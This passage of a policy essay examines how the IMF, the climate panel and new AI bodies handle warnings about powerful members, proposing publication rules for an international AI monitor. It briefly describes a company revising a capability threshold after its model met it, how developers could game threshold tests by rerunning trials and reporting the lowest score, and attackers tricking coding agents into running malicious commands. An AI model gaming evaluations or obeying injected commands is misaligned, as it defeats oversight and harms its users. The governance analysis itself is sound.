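The best argument for warning a government privately is that a public warning can set off the crisis it describes. In late June 2008 US senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning whether the mortgage lender IndyMac would survive. Depositors withdrew about 1.3 billion dollars over the next 11 days, and regulators closed the company on 11 July. Its regulator blamed Schumer. His letter probably did make IndyMac fail sooner, but his doubts were justified. The US Treasury's inspector general later concluded that reckless lending was the underlying cause of the failure and that the run had affected its timing.

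Almost all the officials the Independent Evaluation Office interviewed thought that the IMF had to point out the risk of a crisis without causing one. Missions therefore gave some sensitive messages orally, including those that the recipients later couldn't remember. An oral warning also lets a government change its policy without appearing to give in, and its officials may speak more freely in return. But the mission can persuade itself that it has done its duty even when the minister has forgotten the warning and nobody else knows about the danger.

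The IMF's experience gives little support to the idea that staff are franker in private. Before 2008, its staff were not much blunter in confidential sessions with the Board than in public, so fear of causing a panic was probably not the main thing holding them back. They may have worried about leaks, but more likely they either hadn't seen the danger or were afraid of the governments, whose representatives were in the room.

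Fear of panic is also a weaker excuse for secrecy when the member is powerful. The Advisory Group thought adverse market reactions were "a problem mostly for smaller countries". This is plausible, because investors have many other sources of information about American banks and few about those of a small country. No new panic followed the IMF's alarming loss estimate of April 2008. So a large member that asks for secrecy to avoid panic should have to produce some evidence.

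A public warning may raise the probability of the harm from p to q, but it may also let others prepare and so reduce the damage from L to K. Publishing is better than silence if qK is less than pL. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, which would do 100 in damage. If a public warning doubled that chance but cut the damage to 60, the expected loss would rise from 10 to 12. A written warning to all the governments might raise the chance only to 11 percent, because of leaks, and cut the damage to 70, for an expected loss of 7.7. In this invented case the private warning is best, but only because it goes to every government. Telling the host government alone would do little to reduce the damage elsewhere.

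With AI, q will often be close to p, because a model doesn't become better at attacking power stations when people believe it can, whereas a bank can fail because its depositors believe it's in trouble. There are exceptions, since the news that a model can do something may encourage criminals to try it or a rival company to hurry. Describing the method would be worse, but a monitor can usually leave it out and still name the model, the country and the likely damage.

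Software security offers a good compromise between private and public warning. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, reports each one privately to the software's maker and normally allows 90 days for a fix before publishing, so the maker can't keep the warning secret forever. A monitor could similarly give an AI company and its host government a written warning, send it to the other members a week later and publish it after 30 days. If people were already exploiting the danger, the monitor would send the warning to everyone at once. Companies could weaken this system by asking for an extension whenever a deadline approaches, so someone other than the company's government should decide whether to grant one, and the final report should include the number granted.

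The IMF has kept one formal channel for private warnings. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20 asked it to conduct an Early Warning Exercise with the organisation that soon became the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Since 2009, the two have presented the results to finance ministers and central bank governors at the IMF's spring and autumn meetings. They look for unlikely events that would do great damage, the kind of danger Rajan had described at Jackson Hole. The exercise also covers rich countries, unlike the original Vulnerability Exercise.

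There is little public evidence of whether the Early Warning Exercise works. The IMF described its methods in 2010 but keeps the presentations confidential, so outsiders can't check whether staff name powerful members, give likelihoods or predict anything correctly. The exercise at least gives ministers a regular occasion to think about disasters, which busy people may need, but the confidential sessions before 2008 gave directors such an occasion too. The IMF could make the exercise much easier to judge by releasing each presentation after five years, when most of the market-sensitive material would be out of date. Staff would also have a reason not to present a harmless list of risks if they expected outsiders to read it later.

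### When governments approve the text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) goes further than the IMF and lets governments approve the most widely read part of its reports. Scientists write a long report and a short Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates then meet the scientists, usually for about a week, and go through the summary line by line. A sentence passes only when no government still objects. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the long report, but delegates can insist on leaving something out. Governments accept the long report as a whole and do not edit it line by line.

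At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, delegates discussed a summary of a report on how to reduce emissions. The draft included charts that grouped countries by income and showed that emissions had grown fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Several developing countries objected, partly because negotiations on a new climate treaty were under way and the categories might influence what each country had to do. The delegates removed the charts and the text based on the same grouping. The charts remained in the longer report, where far fewer people would see them. David Victor and two colleagues who had helped write the report described the episode in *Science* that July.

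Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained to the organisers about another part of the same summary. He wrote that delegates accepted his section only after the authors cut almost three-quarters of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. He thought government representatives had a conflict of interest because they were also negotiating the policies it discussed.

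Approval makes it harder for a government to disown the result. In 2021 governments, including those of large oil exporters, approved a summary that called human influence on the climate "unequivocal". A diplomat who disputes that sentence now has to explain why his own government accepted it. Approval also makes delegates read the text closely, which may be the only time anyone in some ministries does. But governments can still resist a report after approving its summary. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at a UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would only agree to note it.

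Approval seems to work much better for findings about the world than for findings about members. The finding that human activity is warming the planet implicates every country, so no single government has a special reason to block it. The charts that the delegates removed in Berlin came closest to showing who was responsible. An AI monitoring body would mostly make findings about members, such as that a particular American model can hack into power stations. Requiring approval would therefore let the United States veto the warnings that the other members most needed. The body could still ask governments to approve a general summary of the science, as long as they couldn't change or block warnings about particular systems.

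### "Advanced intelligence technologies"

In October 2026 members of the IMF argued over what to call AI. Their ministers meet twice a year in the International Monetary and Financial Committee, which steers the IMF. In a statement issued in Bangkok on 17 October, the committee said that the uncertain impact of "advanced intelligence technologies", together with rising bond yields in major economies, "could amplify macro-financial vulnerabilities", according to The Straits Times. The statement did not mention artificial intelligence by name.

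The committee had used the ordinary term until then. Its October 2025 statement (IMF, 2025) promised closer surveillance of "systemic risks stemming from AI", among other things. Its April 2026 statement, also from the IMF, repeated the promise and spelled out "artificial intelligence".

Between April and October the American government began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". On 23 September, ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reported that the State Department had ordered diplomats in its international organisations bureau to use the new term in all communications. Three days later China's foreign ministry said it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An executive order of 29 September required federal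 agencies to use the term too. In the week of the Bangkok meetings, a senior US Treasury official told Reuters that Washington was pressing other IMF members to include it in the committee's statement.

A Chinese summary of the Reuters story, 金融界's *美国推动全球“AI”改口“SI”，谋求写入国际货币基金组织声明* (2026), described two options if the members couldn't agree. The committee's chair, Saudi Arabia's finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan, could issue a statement in his own name, or the text could use a neutral phrase such as "new technologies". The final text seems to mix the two, since it was a chair's statement but Al-Jadaan told Reuters that all members had agreed on the language. Chair's statements had become routine by then. The Bretton Woods Project (2026), which follows the IMF and the World Bank critically, counted the April meeting as the eighth without a joint statement and blamed rivalry between the major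 shareholders.

American pressure probably had something to do with the change, since the committee had used the old term six months earlier and dropped it in the same week that its largest member, the United States, asked for a different one. But none of these reports says who proposed the phrase, who objected to "super intelligence" or whether anyone wanted to keep "artificial intelligence". The United States did not get the words it wanted, and it isn't obvious that China blocked them, since China had already said it respected them.

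This was a political statement by ministers, so it does not show that anyone softened a finding by IMF staff. It also didn't drop a warning about any particular country, because the earlier statements hadn't named one either. If the United States had succeeded, the text would have made the technology sound more formidable, so pressure from a powerful member doesn't always make a text milder.

A change of name can still make monitoring harder. Bello points out that researchers already use "superintelligence" for systems smarter than humans in every area. If governments apply the word to every AI system, they can no longer use it to mark the point at which a more capable one needs closer checks. The problem with "advanced intelligence technologies" is that nobody can tell what it includes. A monitoring body should define its terms in its founding rules and keep using them, so that readers can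 compare one year's warning with the next. A member that wants another word could use it in its own replies.

### Rules for publication

The Advisory Group discussed letting IMF staff issue reports without the Board's endorsement, to encourage openness and reduce political interference. Country reports already contain the staff's own appraisal, so the main change would be that directors could no longer delay a report or attach a milder summing-up before publication, though they could still criticise it afterwards. For a body that covers two rival powers, letting staff publish without endorsement is probably the most valuable rule available, because it gives governments no occasion to bargain over each other's reports.

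Bypassing the Board also gives more power to whoever runs the staff. Managers could interfere with the monitor's findings, as they did at the World Bank when China's ranking was raised, and the director would answer to no one before publication. The team that made the finding should therefore sign it, and the other members should receive the signed version along with any changes that managers made. A criticised government will dismiss the report as the opinion of a few employees, but it would find a way to dismiss any report it disliked.

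Printing the member's reply alongside the warning makes publication without consent fairer. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, includes the agencies' comments in its reports and sets a deadline for them. Replies can correct mistakes, and readers can learn a lot from a reply that disputes a finding's tone but none of its facts. A government could abuse the right of reply by sending 80 pages in response to a two-page finding, or by never replying and then complaining that the monitor hadn't heard its side. So the reply should be no longer than the finding, and the report should come out on time without it if necessary. The monitor also needs a chance to answer new claims, or the member could use the last word to publish a test result that no outsider has seen.

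Fixed dates remove the decision about when to publish. British statisticians announce in advance when unemployment figures will appear, so that ministers cannot hold back a bad number until after an election. If everyone knows that a monitor reports on 1 March and 1 September, they will notice a delay. But a company that expects criticism could release its model on 2 September and have almost six months before the next report, and a government could delay its answers until the deadline has passed. Staff may also hold back an urgent finding because the next report is only ten weeks away. In that time, a company could release a new model and others could copy what it does.

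A monitor therefore also needs a way to issue warnings between reports. It could be required to publish a notice whenever a model crosses a threshold, such as taking over a test network in at least three of ten attempts. Nobody would then have to decide whether to offend the member. The leaders' call for control of frontier AI, which had signatories from 29 countries by late October 2026, proposes an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Bello objects that states cannot act on a threshold they haven't defined together, or that nobody can measure.

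Companies already set their own thresholds, and she describes how one changed. Anthropic had promised stronger precautions for models that could "significantly help" certain groups to make chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 it acknowledged that a new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but said that the model did not reach the level of risk it had meant. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, since the first threshold written for a new danger will often be badly worded. But a company that can revise a threshold after its model has reached it is under little constraint. An international body could allow revisions only for models that had not yet been tested.

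Companies can also take advantage of chance. Suppose a model succeeds 40 percent of the time and the threshold is three successes in ten attempts. In a single set of ten, the model will still score below the threshold about 17 percent of the time. If the company can run three sets and report the lowest, the chance of a score below the threshold rises to about 42 percent. A single set of 100 attempts, with the threshold at 30 successes, would bring that chance below 2 percent. The monitor should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them.

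Thresholds also create a political problem, as the dispute over China's currency illustrates. The more a label embarrasses a member, the harder the member will fight to avoid it, and staff may start to doubt a measurement they would have accepted for a smaller country. A scale with several levels would help, because each step would matter less than a single alarm. The monitor should also publish the measurement itself, so that a model just below a threshold doesn't look safe.

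A monitor should keep some details out of the public report, and could put dangerous technical material in a restricted annex. This would apply the "transparent and tiered disclosure" that Jackson and colleagues call for in their work on AI risk models. For example, the public report could name a model that can disable a common type of power-station controller, and include its success rate in tests and advice for operators. The method would go in the annex. Operators and the controller's makers need some of that information to fix the flaw, but the annex can't go to every member, because most governments don't need it and a few might use it to attack their neighbours.

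Restricted annexes are easy to abuse, because a government can describe almost any embarrassing fact as dangerous. It might ask the monitor to move the model's name into the annex, then the success rate, until the public version says only that some advanced systems pose challenges. The founding rules should therefore forbid moving the model, the company, the country, or the likelihood or size of the harm into the annex. Security experts from outside the host country could decide on the rest, and the public report should state how many pages they withheld and when they will review them. If the makers have fixed the controller by then, most of the annex can probably be published.

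## Checking the monitor: what changed at the IMF after 2011

Outsiders know a lot about the IMF's silence before 2008 because the IMF funds an office to examine its work and lets it publish the results. A new monitoring body needs a similar office from the start, since its members will rarely volunteer to investigate why it was lenient with them.

Several rules give the Independent Evaluation Office its freedom. The Executive Board appoints the director for a single six-year term, and the director cannot join the IMF's staff afterwards, so the director has no second term or later IMF job to seek. The director chooses the subjects after consulting the Board and Management, and hires a team mostly from outside the IMF. Management can comment on a report but cannot rewrite it, and the IMF publishes the report unless the Board makes an exception.

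These rules protect the office from Management better than from governments. The Board approves the office's budget, can dismiss its director and decides which recommendations to accept. Its members represent governments, and the office may be examining whether the IMF was too gentle with those same governments. The office must also stay out of current operations, so it can't step in while someone is softening a report. And it depends on written records. Its 2016 study of the IMF's part in the euro-area rescues found that staff had prepared many documents outside the usual channels, and the office couldn't always establish who had made a decision. A monitoring body could reduce this problem by keeping every draft in one system that never deletes old versions.

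The office was slow to evaluate the pre-crisis years. The evaluators held their first workshop in July 2009, two years after the crisis began, and published their findings in February 2011, more than three years after the Managing Director of 2006 had left. An AI monitor that waited as long would learn how it had handled models that hardly anyone still used. Its evaluator should therefore produce a short review within a few months of any serious accident, and save slower studies for patterns across many cases.

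The IMF Independent Evaluation Office wrote that many of the causes it identified "had been flagged before but had not been fully addressed". In July 2004 the IMF's own review of surveillance had found that country teams weren't using financial analysis. The next year an outside group led by William McDonough, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, complained of a "silo mentality". In March 2006 the Managing Director ordered staff to cover financial weaknesses in their reports, and three months later the team on the United States wrote the reassuring review that colleagues later cited as best practice. The IMF had also promised reforms after earlier crises and never carried out some of them.

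### Five recommendations and what became of them

The evaluators made five broad recommendations in 2011, each with suggestions for carrying it out:

1. Encourage candour and dissent, for instance by inviting outside analysts to Board discussions and recording minority views in the chair's summing-up.
2. Strengthen the incentives to "speak truth to power". Management and the Board should support sound analysis that a government dislikes, and an outside consultant should regularly ask staff whether they feel able to challenge governments.
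3. Connect financial analysis to the reviews of each economy, with harsher stress tests and experienced financial experts on missions to the largest members.
4. Break down the silos by having departments work together from the start of a review.
5. Give members one clear message about the world economy and its risks, either by integrating the two flagship reports more closely or by issuing a short separate one.

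The IMF did the most about the third. In 2010 it made stability assessments compulsory for the 25 largest financial sectors. That number had risen to 29 by 2013, and the IMF raised it to 47 in 2021, though it examines some of them only every ten years. China and the United States had both stayed out of the programme before the crisis. In China's latest assessment, in 2025, the IMF tested the solvency of 55 banks and the access to cash of 111. It found the largest banks resilient, but saw significant weaknesses in property and in the companies through which local governments borrow.

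A compulsory examination doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results. In the IMF's *United States 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026), staff wrote that the United States had not addressed the failings in bank supervision exposed by the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and others. It also had yet to carry out a range of recommendations from its 2020 assessment. The IMF's advice had little effect, but the report was candid, especially coming from an institution that in 2007 recommended American supervision to other countries.

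The IMF also began to look harder at the harm one member can do to others. Before 2008 it had paid too little attention to how trouble in the United States could spread. In 2011 it published "spillover reports" on the United States, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the euro area, which traced how their policies affected other countries. The Integrated Surveillance Decision of 2012 made such effects a regular part of country reviews, and the IMF later moved the analysis from the separate reports into the *World Economic Outlook*. In the 2026 review of the United States, for example, staff concluded that the policy changes of 2025 would, on balance, hurt other countries. They expected Canada, China and Mexico to suffer most from slower growth, and warned that countries in Latin America and the Caribbean would receive less money from migrants.

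Progress on the second recommendation has been slower. In May 2026 Mühleisen, who once ran the department that reviews country reports, was still proposing regular surveys to check whether staff's messages get through clearance intact. The evaluators had suggested much the same thing 15 years earlier. A one-off IMF survey for the 2022 safeguards review found that staff were still uneasy.

The third recommendation fared better than the second, probably because the IMF can schedule assessments and count how many it has completed, but can't easily verify that a department head will defend an economist against an angry finance ministry. The fifth recommendation should have been easy to carry out, yet the IMF still publishes its two flagship reports separately.

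In 2016 the IMF set up a procedure for members who think it has treated them unfairly. The number of complaints is a poor measure of evenhandedness. A government has a reason to complain if it thinks a report on its own economy is too harsh, but to complain that the report on the United States is too gentle, it would have to start a quarrel with Washington over something staff left out. A cross-country comparison like Wagner's is much more likely to find such an omission.

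### What later evaluators found

The office's 2013 study of the IMF as a trusted advisor found that opinions of the IMF had improved since the crisis but still varied by region and type of country. Officials in Asia, Latin America and the large emerging economies were the most sceptical, and those in large advanced economies the most indifferent. The evaluators recognised an inherent tension between advising a government in confidence and warning the world about it. If rich countries hardly value the IMF's advice, it gains little by softening its message to preserve its relationship with them.

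The 2014 study of recurring issues reviewed the office's first 20 evaluations. It found that the IMF kept having trouble with evenhandedness, silos, attention to risk and uncertainty, knowledge of local conditions, and guidance from the Board. The pre-crisis report had found several of the same faults three years earlier. Mühleisen notes that both studies documented a tendency to soften reviews of larger economies. But the 20 evaluations were published over more than a decade and mostly describe the IMF before its reforms, so the 2014 list is poor evidence that the reforms had failed.

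The 2019 evaluation of financial surveillance was a fairer test, because it covered work done since the crisis. The evaluators found that the work had improved substantially, but that its quality was uneven and too few people had financial expertise. They pointed out that compulsory assessments of the biggest financial sectors took resources that the IMF could have spent on other vulnerable countries. If a monitor with a fixed budget examines its most powerful members every year regardless of what they are doing, it will sometimes miss a danger in a smaller one.

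The latest of these evaluations covered advice on taxes, spending and debt. In December 2025 the Board backed a recommendation that staff explain more clearly how long-term spending needs conflict with keeping debt sustainable, according to Business Report (2025). The directors welcomed the progress already made and left further guidance to the Comprehensive Surveillance Review, the broad review of the IMF's monitoring planned for 2026. There may be good reasons to settle related questions together, but recommendations can also fade when everyone agrees with them and leaves them to the next review.

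### Two reports from 2026

The IMF's 2026 reviews of the United States and China are a better test of its candour than its own accounts of reform. Mühleisen cited several findings from each, including the danger from American debt and the undervaluation of China's currency. Below are those two findings, assessed against the six conditions for a candid warning.

| Condition | American debt | Chinese currency |
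| --- | --- | --- |
| Names the member | Yes | Yes |
| Gives likelihood and size | Calls it a "tail risk", with no probability or cost in the summary | Gives a range for the undervaluation, in an appendix |
| In the headline message | Yes in the country report, only partly in the global ones | Only in general terms |
| While somebody can act | Yes | Yes |
| Tells other members | Yes | Yes |
| As severe as for a weaker member | Unclear | Unclear |

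Both reports are far better than anything the IMF wrote about American banks in 2006. In its review of the United States, the IMF projected that public debt would rise from 124 percent of GDP in 2025 to more than 140 percent by 2031. Almost a third of federal debt securities will fall due within a year. The market for these securities has doubled in eight years, while the dealers who keep it running have lost capacity. IMF staff warned that if this market stopped working properly, the problems would spread to financial markets around the world.

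Staff were also blunt about current policy. In one of their models, the administration's package of tax, spending, tariff and immigration policies raised the poverty rate by 5 percentage points by 2035. They proposed an alternative that included reversing a decade of tariff increases and introducing a 10 percent value-added tax, and estimated that it would leave public debt lower by 36 percent of GDP in 2034. The publication of these findings suggests that the IMF was not afraid to criticise its largest member.

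The wording did change before it reached the Board, though. In the IMF's *Mission Concluding Statement* (2026) of 25 February, staff called the debt "a growing stability risk to the U.S. and global economy". In their appraisal three weeks later, they called it "a growing stability tail risk", and the Board adopted similar words on 1 April. A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage. Someone may have added "tail" to soften the warning, or to make it more exact, since the February statement had already called the risk of a government debt crisis low. Staff did keep some stronger language elsewhere in the final report, where they called the debt "a systemic stability risk".

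The report includes the American authorities' view that the risk was moderate and unlikely to cause systemic trouble. It gives no probability, so readers can't tell how far apart the two sides are.

The IMF does put numbers on some risks. The risk table in its *People’s Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) defines "low" as a probability below 10 percent, "medium" as 10 to 30 percent and "high" as 30 to 50 percent. Staff rated the global risk of "fiscal vulnerabilities and higher long-term interest rates" as high. That entry mentions "major economies" but doesn't name the United States. It also covers milder events than a breakdown of the American debt market, so the high rating doesn't contradict the phrase "tail risk". But a finance minister in another country would most want to know how likely that breakdown is, and can't work it out from either description.

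A second change is harder to explain as an attempt at precision. In February staff wrote that the United States should respect "existing institutional protections" and give enough resources to its tax, financial oversight and statistical agencies. They also said the Federal Reserve's decisions should "remain independent", after President Trump had spent months pressing it to cut interest rates. The March appraisal has only one sentence on institutions, which says that the strong framework "has benefited the economy and should be maintained". Neither the appraisal nor the opening summary mentions the Federal Reserve's independence. The passage on agencies and protections remains in the body of the report, with a warning that weaker institutions could drive away investment.

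Outsiders can't tell who shortened the appraisal or why. It could have been an editor saving space, a manager avoiding a fight, or the team itself responding to new arguments. The Independent Evaluation Office could find out by reading the drafts and interviewing the team, but on its usual timetable it would do so years later. A monitoring body could have its evaluator check a random sample of reports every year, including at least one on each of its most powerful members, and publish any change to a main finding that nobody can justify.

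The report was also late. The Nation Thailand reported that it was the IMF's first regular review of the United States under the second Trump administration. The previous one dated from 2024, so the IMF completed no regular review of its largest member in 2025, the year of the big tariff increases and a major tax law. It did criticise the tariffs in its global reports in the meantime. But an annual review matters most when policy changes sharply, so a monitor should have to explain publicly why it has skipped one.

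### How undervalued is the yuan?

In the review of China, staff calculated that the currency was undervalued by 12.1 to 20.7 percent in real terms, meaning after allowing for differences in inflation. The calculation is short. They estimated that China's current account surplus, roughly what it earns from abroad minus what it pays out, was 3.2 percent of GDP after adjusting for the business cycle. Their model put the normal surplus for a country like China at 0.9 percent, which leaves a gap of 2.3. They assumed that a 1 percent rise in the currency's real value would reduce the surplus by 0.14 percent of GDP. Closing the gap would therefore take a rise of

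2.3 / 0.14 ≈ 16.4 percent,

the middle of their range. The ends of the range come from gaps of 1.7 and 2.9 percent of GDP.

The result depends heavily on the 0.14. If the surplus responded by 0.2 instead, the same gap would imply an undervaluation of 11.5 percent. Two other IMF models, which estimate the exchange rate directly, gave about 6 percent. Staff reported these lower figures in the same appendix but based their assessment on the current account. All the methods indicated undervaluation. A headline that the currency was undervalued "by 6 to 21 percent, depending on the method" would have been candid about both the undervaluation and the uncertainty.

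The staff appraisal has no such figure. It describes China's external position as "stronger than the level implied by medium-term fundamentals and desirable policies", which few people outside the field would recognise as a statement about an undervalued currency. The IMF seems to be equally obscure about the United States. In the main summary on that country, staff called the American position "moderately weaker" than fundamentals implied and gave no percentage for the dollar either.

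China's Executive Director rejected the assessment in a written statement published with the report. The director argued that the model leaves out investment flows and trade restrictions, and that exporters had rushed shipments in 2025 to avoid American tariffs. Staff acknowledged the rush as a source of uncertainty and promised to revisit it. The director also disputed the staff's estimate that industrial policy costs China about 4 percent of GDP, said their figures for China, the United States and Europe weren't comparable, and asked them to avoid "double standards". Some of these points are reasonable, and they are much easier to assess in a published reply than in a private negotiation.

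The Board met on 13 February, 65 days after the talks ended, which is the longest its norm allows. In 2008, a delay had kept a damaging label for China's exchange rate from reaching the Board, but this time there was no such delay. An estimate in an appendix is less embarrassing than an official label, which may be partly why this one reached the Board.

It is hard to say whether the IMF judged the United States and China by the same standard. Staff called risks to financial stability "moderate" in the United States and "elevated" in China. The difference is defensible, because China was in the fourth year of a property slump, while the dangers in the United States, such as very high share prices, had not yet caused harm. Still, a smaller country with the same deficits and short-term debts as the United States would probably have received a sharper warning. Staff could defend the milder wording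 by pointing out that investors normally buy American debt in a crisis, but staff before 2008 were just as confident that American markets were different.

### From the country report to the speech

Mühleisen complains mainly that the IMF left these findings out of its most visible messages in the spring of 2026. He is right about the *World Economic Outlook* and the Managing Director's main speech, but the findings were less hidden than this implies. In the April 2026 *Fiscal Monitor*, another regular global report, the IMF named the United States in a warning about governments relying more on short-term debt. It also said that the growing supply of American debt was pushing up borrowing costs around the world. When American interest rates rise for this reason, foreign rates rise almost one for one.

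Journalists also picked up the warnings without relying on the flagship reports. The Nation Thailand called the fiscal danger the IMF's main warning and noted that projected deficits were more than twice Treasury Secretary Bessent's target. Newsday reported that Georgieva had said publicly that the American economy would have done even better without Trump's tariffs. Bloomberg Government covered the review of China under the headline *IMF Warns China's Economic Policies Are Causing Damage to Others* (2026). In July, the IMF set out how China could reduce its current account surplus, partly through a stronger currency, according to Continuum Economics' *China Widening C/A Surplus*.

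The IMF was more positive in person. Its *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) for the American review describes a country that "sits solidly at the frontier globally" in dynamism, know-how and technology. That may well be true, and a fair report should include a country's strengths. But the briefing put praise before criticism, the order officials complained about after 2008.

Mühleisen wants reports on the largest economies to estimate those economies' effects on other countries, and wants the flagship reports and speeches to refer to the estimates. This would take little extra work, since staff have already done most of it. An AI monitor could go further and put the most serious finding about each of its five most powerful members on the first page of its global report, in the words of the team that made it. Managers who wanted to leave out a finding would have to give the other members a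 reason.

### Who decides what the monitor looks at

A large member can also influence which subjects the IMF covers, without asking anyone to soften a finding. In a speech in April 2025, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the IMF was spending too much time and money on climate change, gender and social issues. He wanted it to concentrate on economic stability and to criticise countries such as China whose policies distort trade. He said the IMF must be "a brutal truthteller, and not just to some members", and mocked the title of its 2024 report on trade imbalances, *Imbalances Receding*.

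The IMF has since said much more about China's surplus, but American pressure isn't needed to explain the change. The surplus rose from 1.4 percent of GDP in 2023 to an estimated 3.3 percent in 2025, and the currency had lost about 14 percent of its real value since 2021. Any competent monitor would have paid more attention. Since American pressure and the facts both gave the staff reason to say more, the case can't show which of them influenced the staff. A clearer test would be a subject on which American pressure and the facts would lead the staff to different conclusions.

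Climate policy comes closer to being one. The 2026 review of the United States has no section on it. Staff noted in a passage about taxes that ending green subsidies would make it harder to cut emissions, but their appraisal doesn't mention the climate. Several Board members, however, asked for more attention to global climate goals in American energy policy. The appraisal of China, the world's largest emitter, also leaves out climate. Since discussing climate policy is voluntary for the largest emitters, the omission could reflect a government's refusal, the staff's own priorities or a general retreat from the subject.

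The Independent Evaluation Office published an evaluation of the IMF's climate work in June 2026, despite American objections. This is a good argument for letting an evaluator choose its own subjects, because a monitor's managers can drop a topic by moving two analysts to other work, which leaves no weak report for anyone to criticise.

Members are entitled to argue about the IMF's priorities, since its budget is limited. Part of Bessent's complaint was about whether climate and gender belong to its job at all. But members' priorities did harm in the years before the 2008 crisis. The evaluators found that the 2007 decision on exchange rates drew staff away from more urgent problems, and that staff cuts in 2008 took up senior managers' attention at a critical time. The equivalent for an AI body would be a powerful state persuading it to spend a year on deepfakes while companies in that state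 begin to automate their own research.

Founders could set a short list of subjects that the body must cover every year for every leading AI power, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Members could add subjects but could remove the original ones only by public vote. The list would need regular revision because a fixed one would eventually miss new dangers. The evaluator could propose additions and report each year which subjects had lost staff and who had asked for the change.

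The Comprehensive Surveillance Review was the IMF's chance to deal with some of this. According to the IMF, the ministers' committee was still waiting for the review to be finished in April 2026 and wanted surveillance to be rigorous and evenhanded. Mühleisen had suggested judging the review by whether the flagship reports and speeches at the October meetings in Bangkok used the findings about individual countries. The ministers' statement from Bangkok warned about rising bond yields in "major economies" without saying which ones. Ministers had to agree on the wording, so it is poor evidence of what staff would have written. A better check is whether the most serious finding from each new review of the United States and China appears six months later in the first two pages of the *World Economic Outlook*.

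## How existing and proposed AI bodies measure up

No international body yet reviews countries' handling of AI the way the IMF reviews their economies. Two groups of scientists publish reports on AI in general, and a network of government institutes compares ways of testing it. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed stronger bodies. The existing bodies have published little, but enough to show whom they will name and for what.

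### The bodies that already exist

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) summarises and analyses existing research. Its mandate excludes military AI and bars it from telling governments what to do. It has no right to demand data and no laboratory of its own, so it depends on what companies, academics and national institutes publish. In its first report, the panel (2026) wrote that even government experts mostly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share".

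The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has better clearance rules than the IMF. Its members promise not to take instructions from any government, and their findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance. No delegate can remove a chart from its report, as delegates did from the climate panel's summary in Berlin. Every government and the public received the report on the same morning, Secretary-General Guterres said at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

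The panel's members have to agree broadly, but none has to endorse every point in the July report, which represents "a broad consensus". One reluctant expert therefore can't block a passage. But the panel didn't record who disagreed about what, so a reader can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or a compromise.

Some outsiders doubt that the panel is independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel has not explained how it secures or demonstrates its independence. Ahmed alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) that the panel has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed. Such ties would be a good reason to read the panel's judgements of those companies carefully, though they wouldn't show that anyone altered those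 judgements. The panel thanked four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Neither the United States nor China is among them, so neither can threaten to stop paying.

Independence from governments also has a drawback. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments attuned to political realities. If he is right, the panel may have little trouble writing warnings, but governments may easily ignore them.

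The International AI Safety Report predates the UN panel. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, leads the report, and more than 100 experts contribute. About 30 governments and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts but can't veto them. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Like the UN panel, the report summarises published research and recommends no policies. Its reviewers include people from companies it covers, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These reviewers catch mistakes, but their involvement also lets the companies see unfavourable findings before publication.

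The two reports are not fully independent. Bengio worked on both, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including the companies' information advantage and the difficulty of acting before there is enough evidence. If the earlier report is wrong on one of these points, the UN panel's report probably is too.

Institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed a network in 2024 to compare how they test AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan belong to it, but China does not. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the members chose a new name without the word "safety". In a 2025 exercise on testing AI agents, they focused on how to run the tests rather than on which models did badly. Some of these institutes can examine models before release, which neither group of scientists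 can do. But the network doesn't issue joint verdicts on companies, so any verdict comes from a single institute and carries its government's name.

### What the UN panel wrote in July

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI freely named countries and companies when it described the AI market. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The panel also named three companies that each have at least 80 percent of the market for a step in making advanced chips.

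The panel was much less specific about harm. It described the death of a 14-year-old boy after a chatbot had drawn him into a sexual fantasy, and it quoted the chatbot's last messages to him, but it didn't name the company behind the chatbot. The company's name was already public, because the boy's mother had told the story to the US Congress. The panel also described a case in which someone used a clone of a head of state's voice to phone voters and urge them to stay at home, but it named neither the head of state nor the country.

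The panel also reported that attackers had tricked "widely used" AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts, but it didn't name the agents. A bank that uses a coding agent would have to look up the cited study to find out whether the figure applies to its agent.

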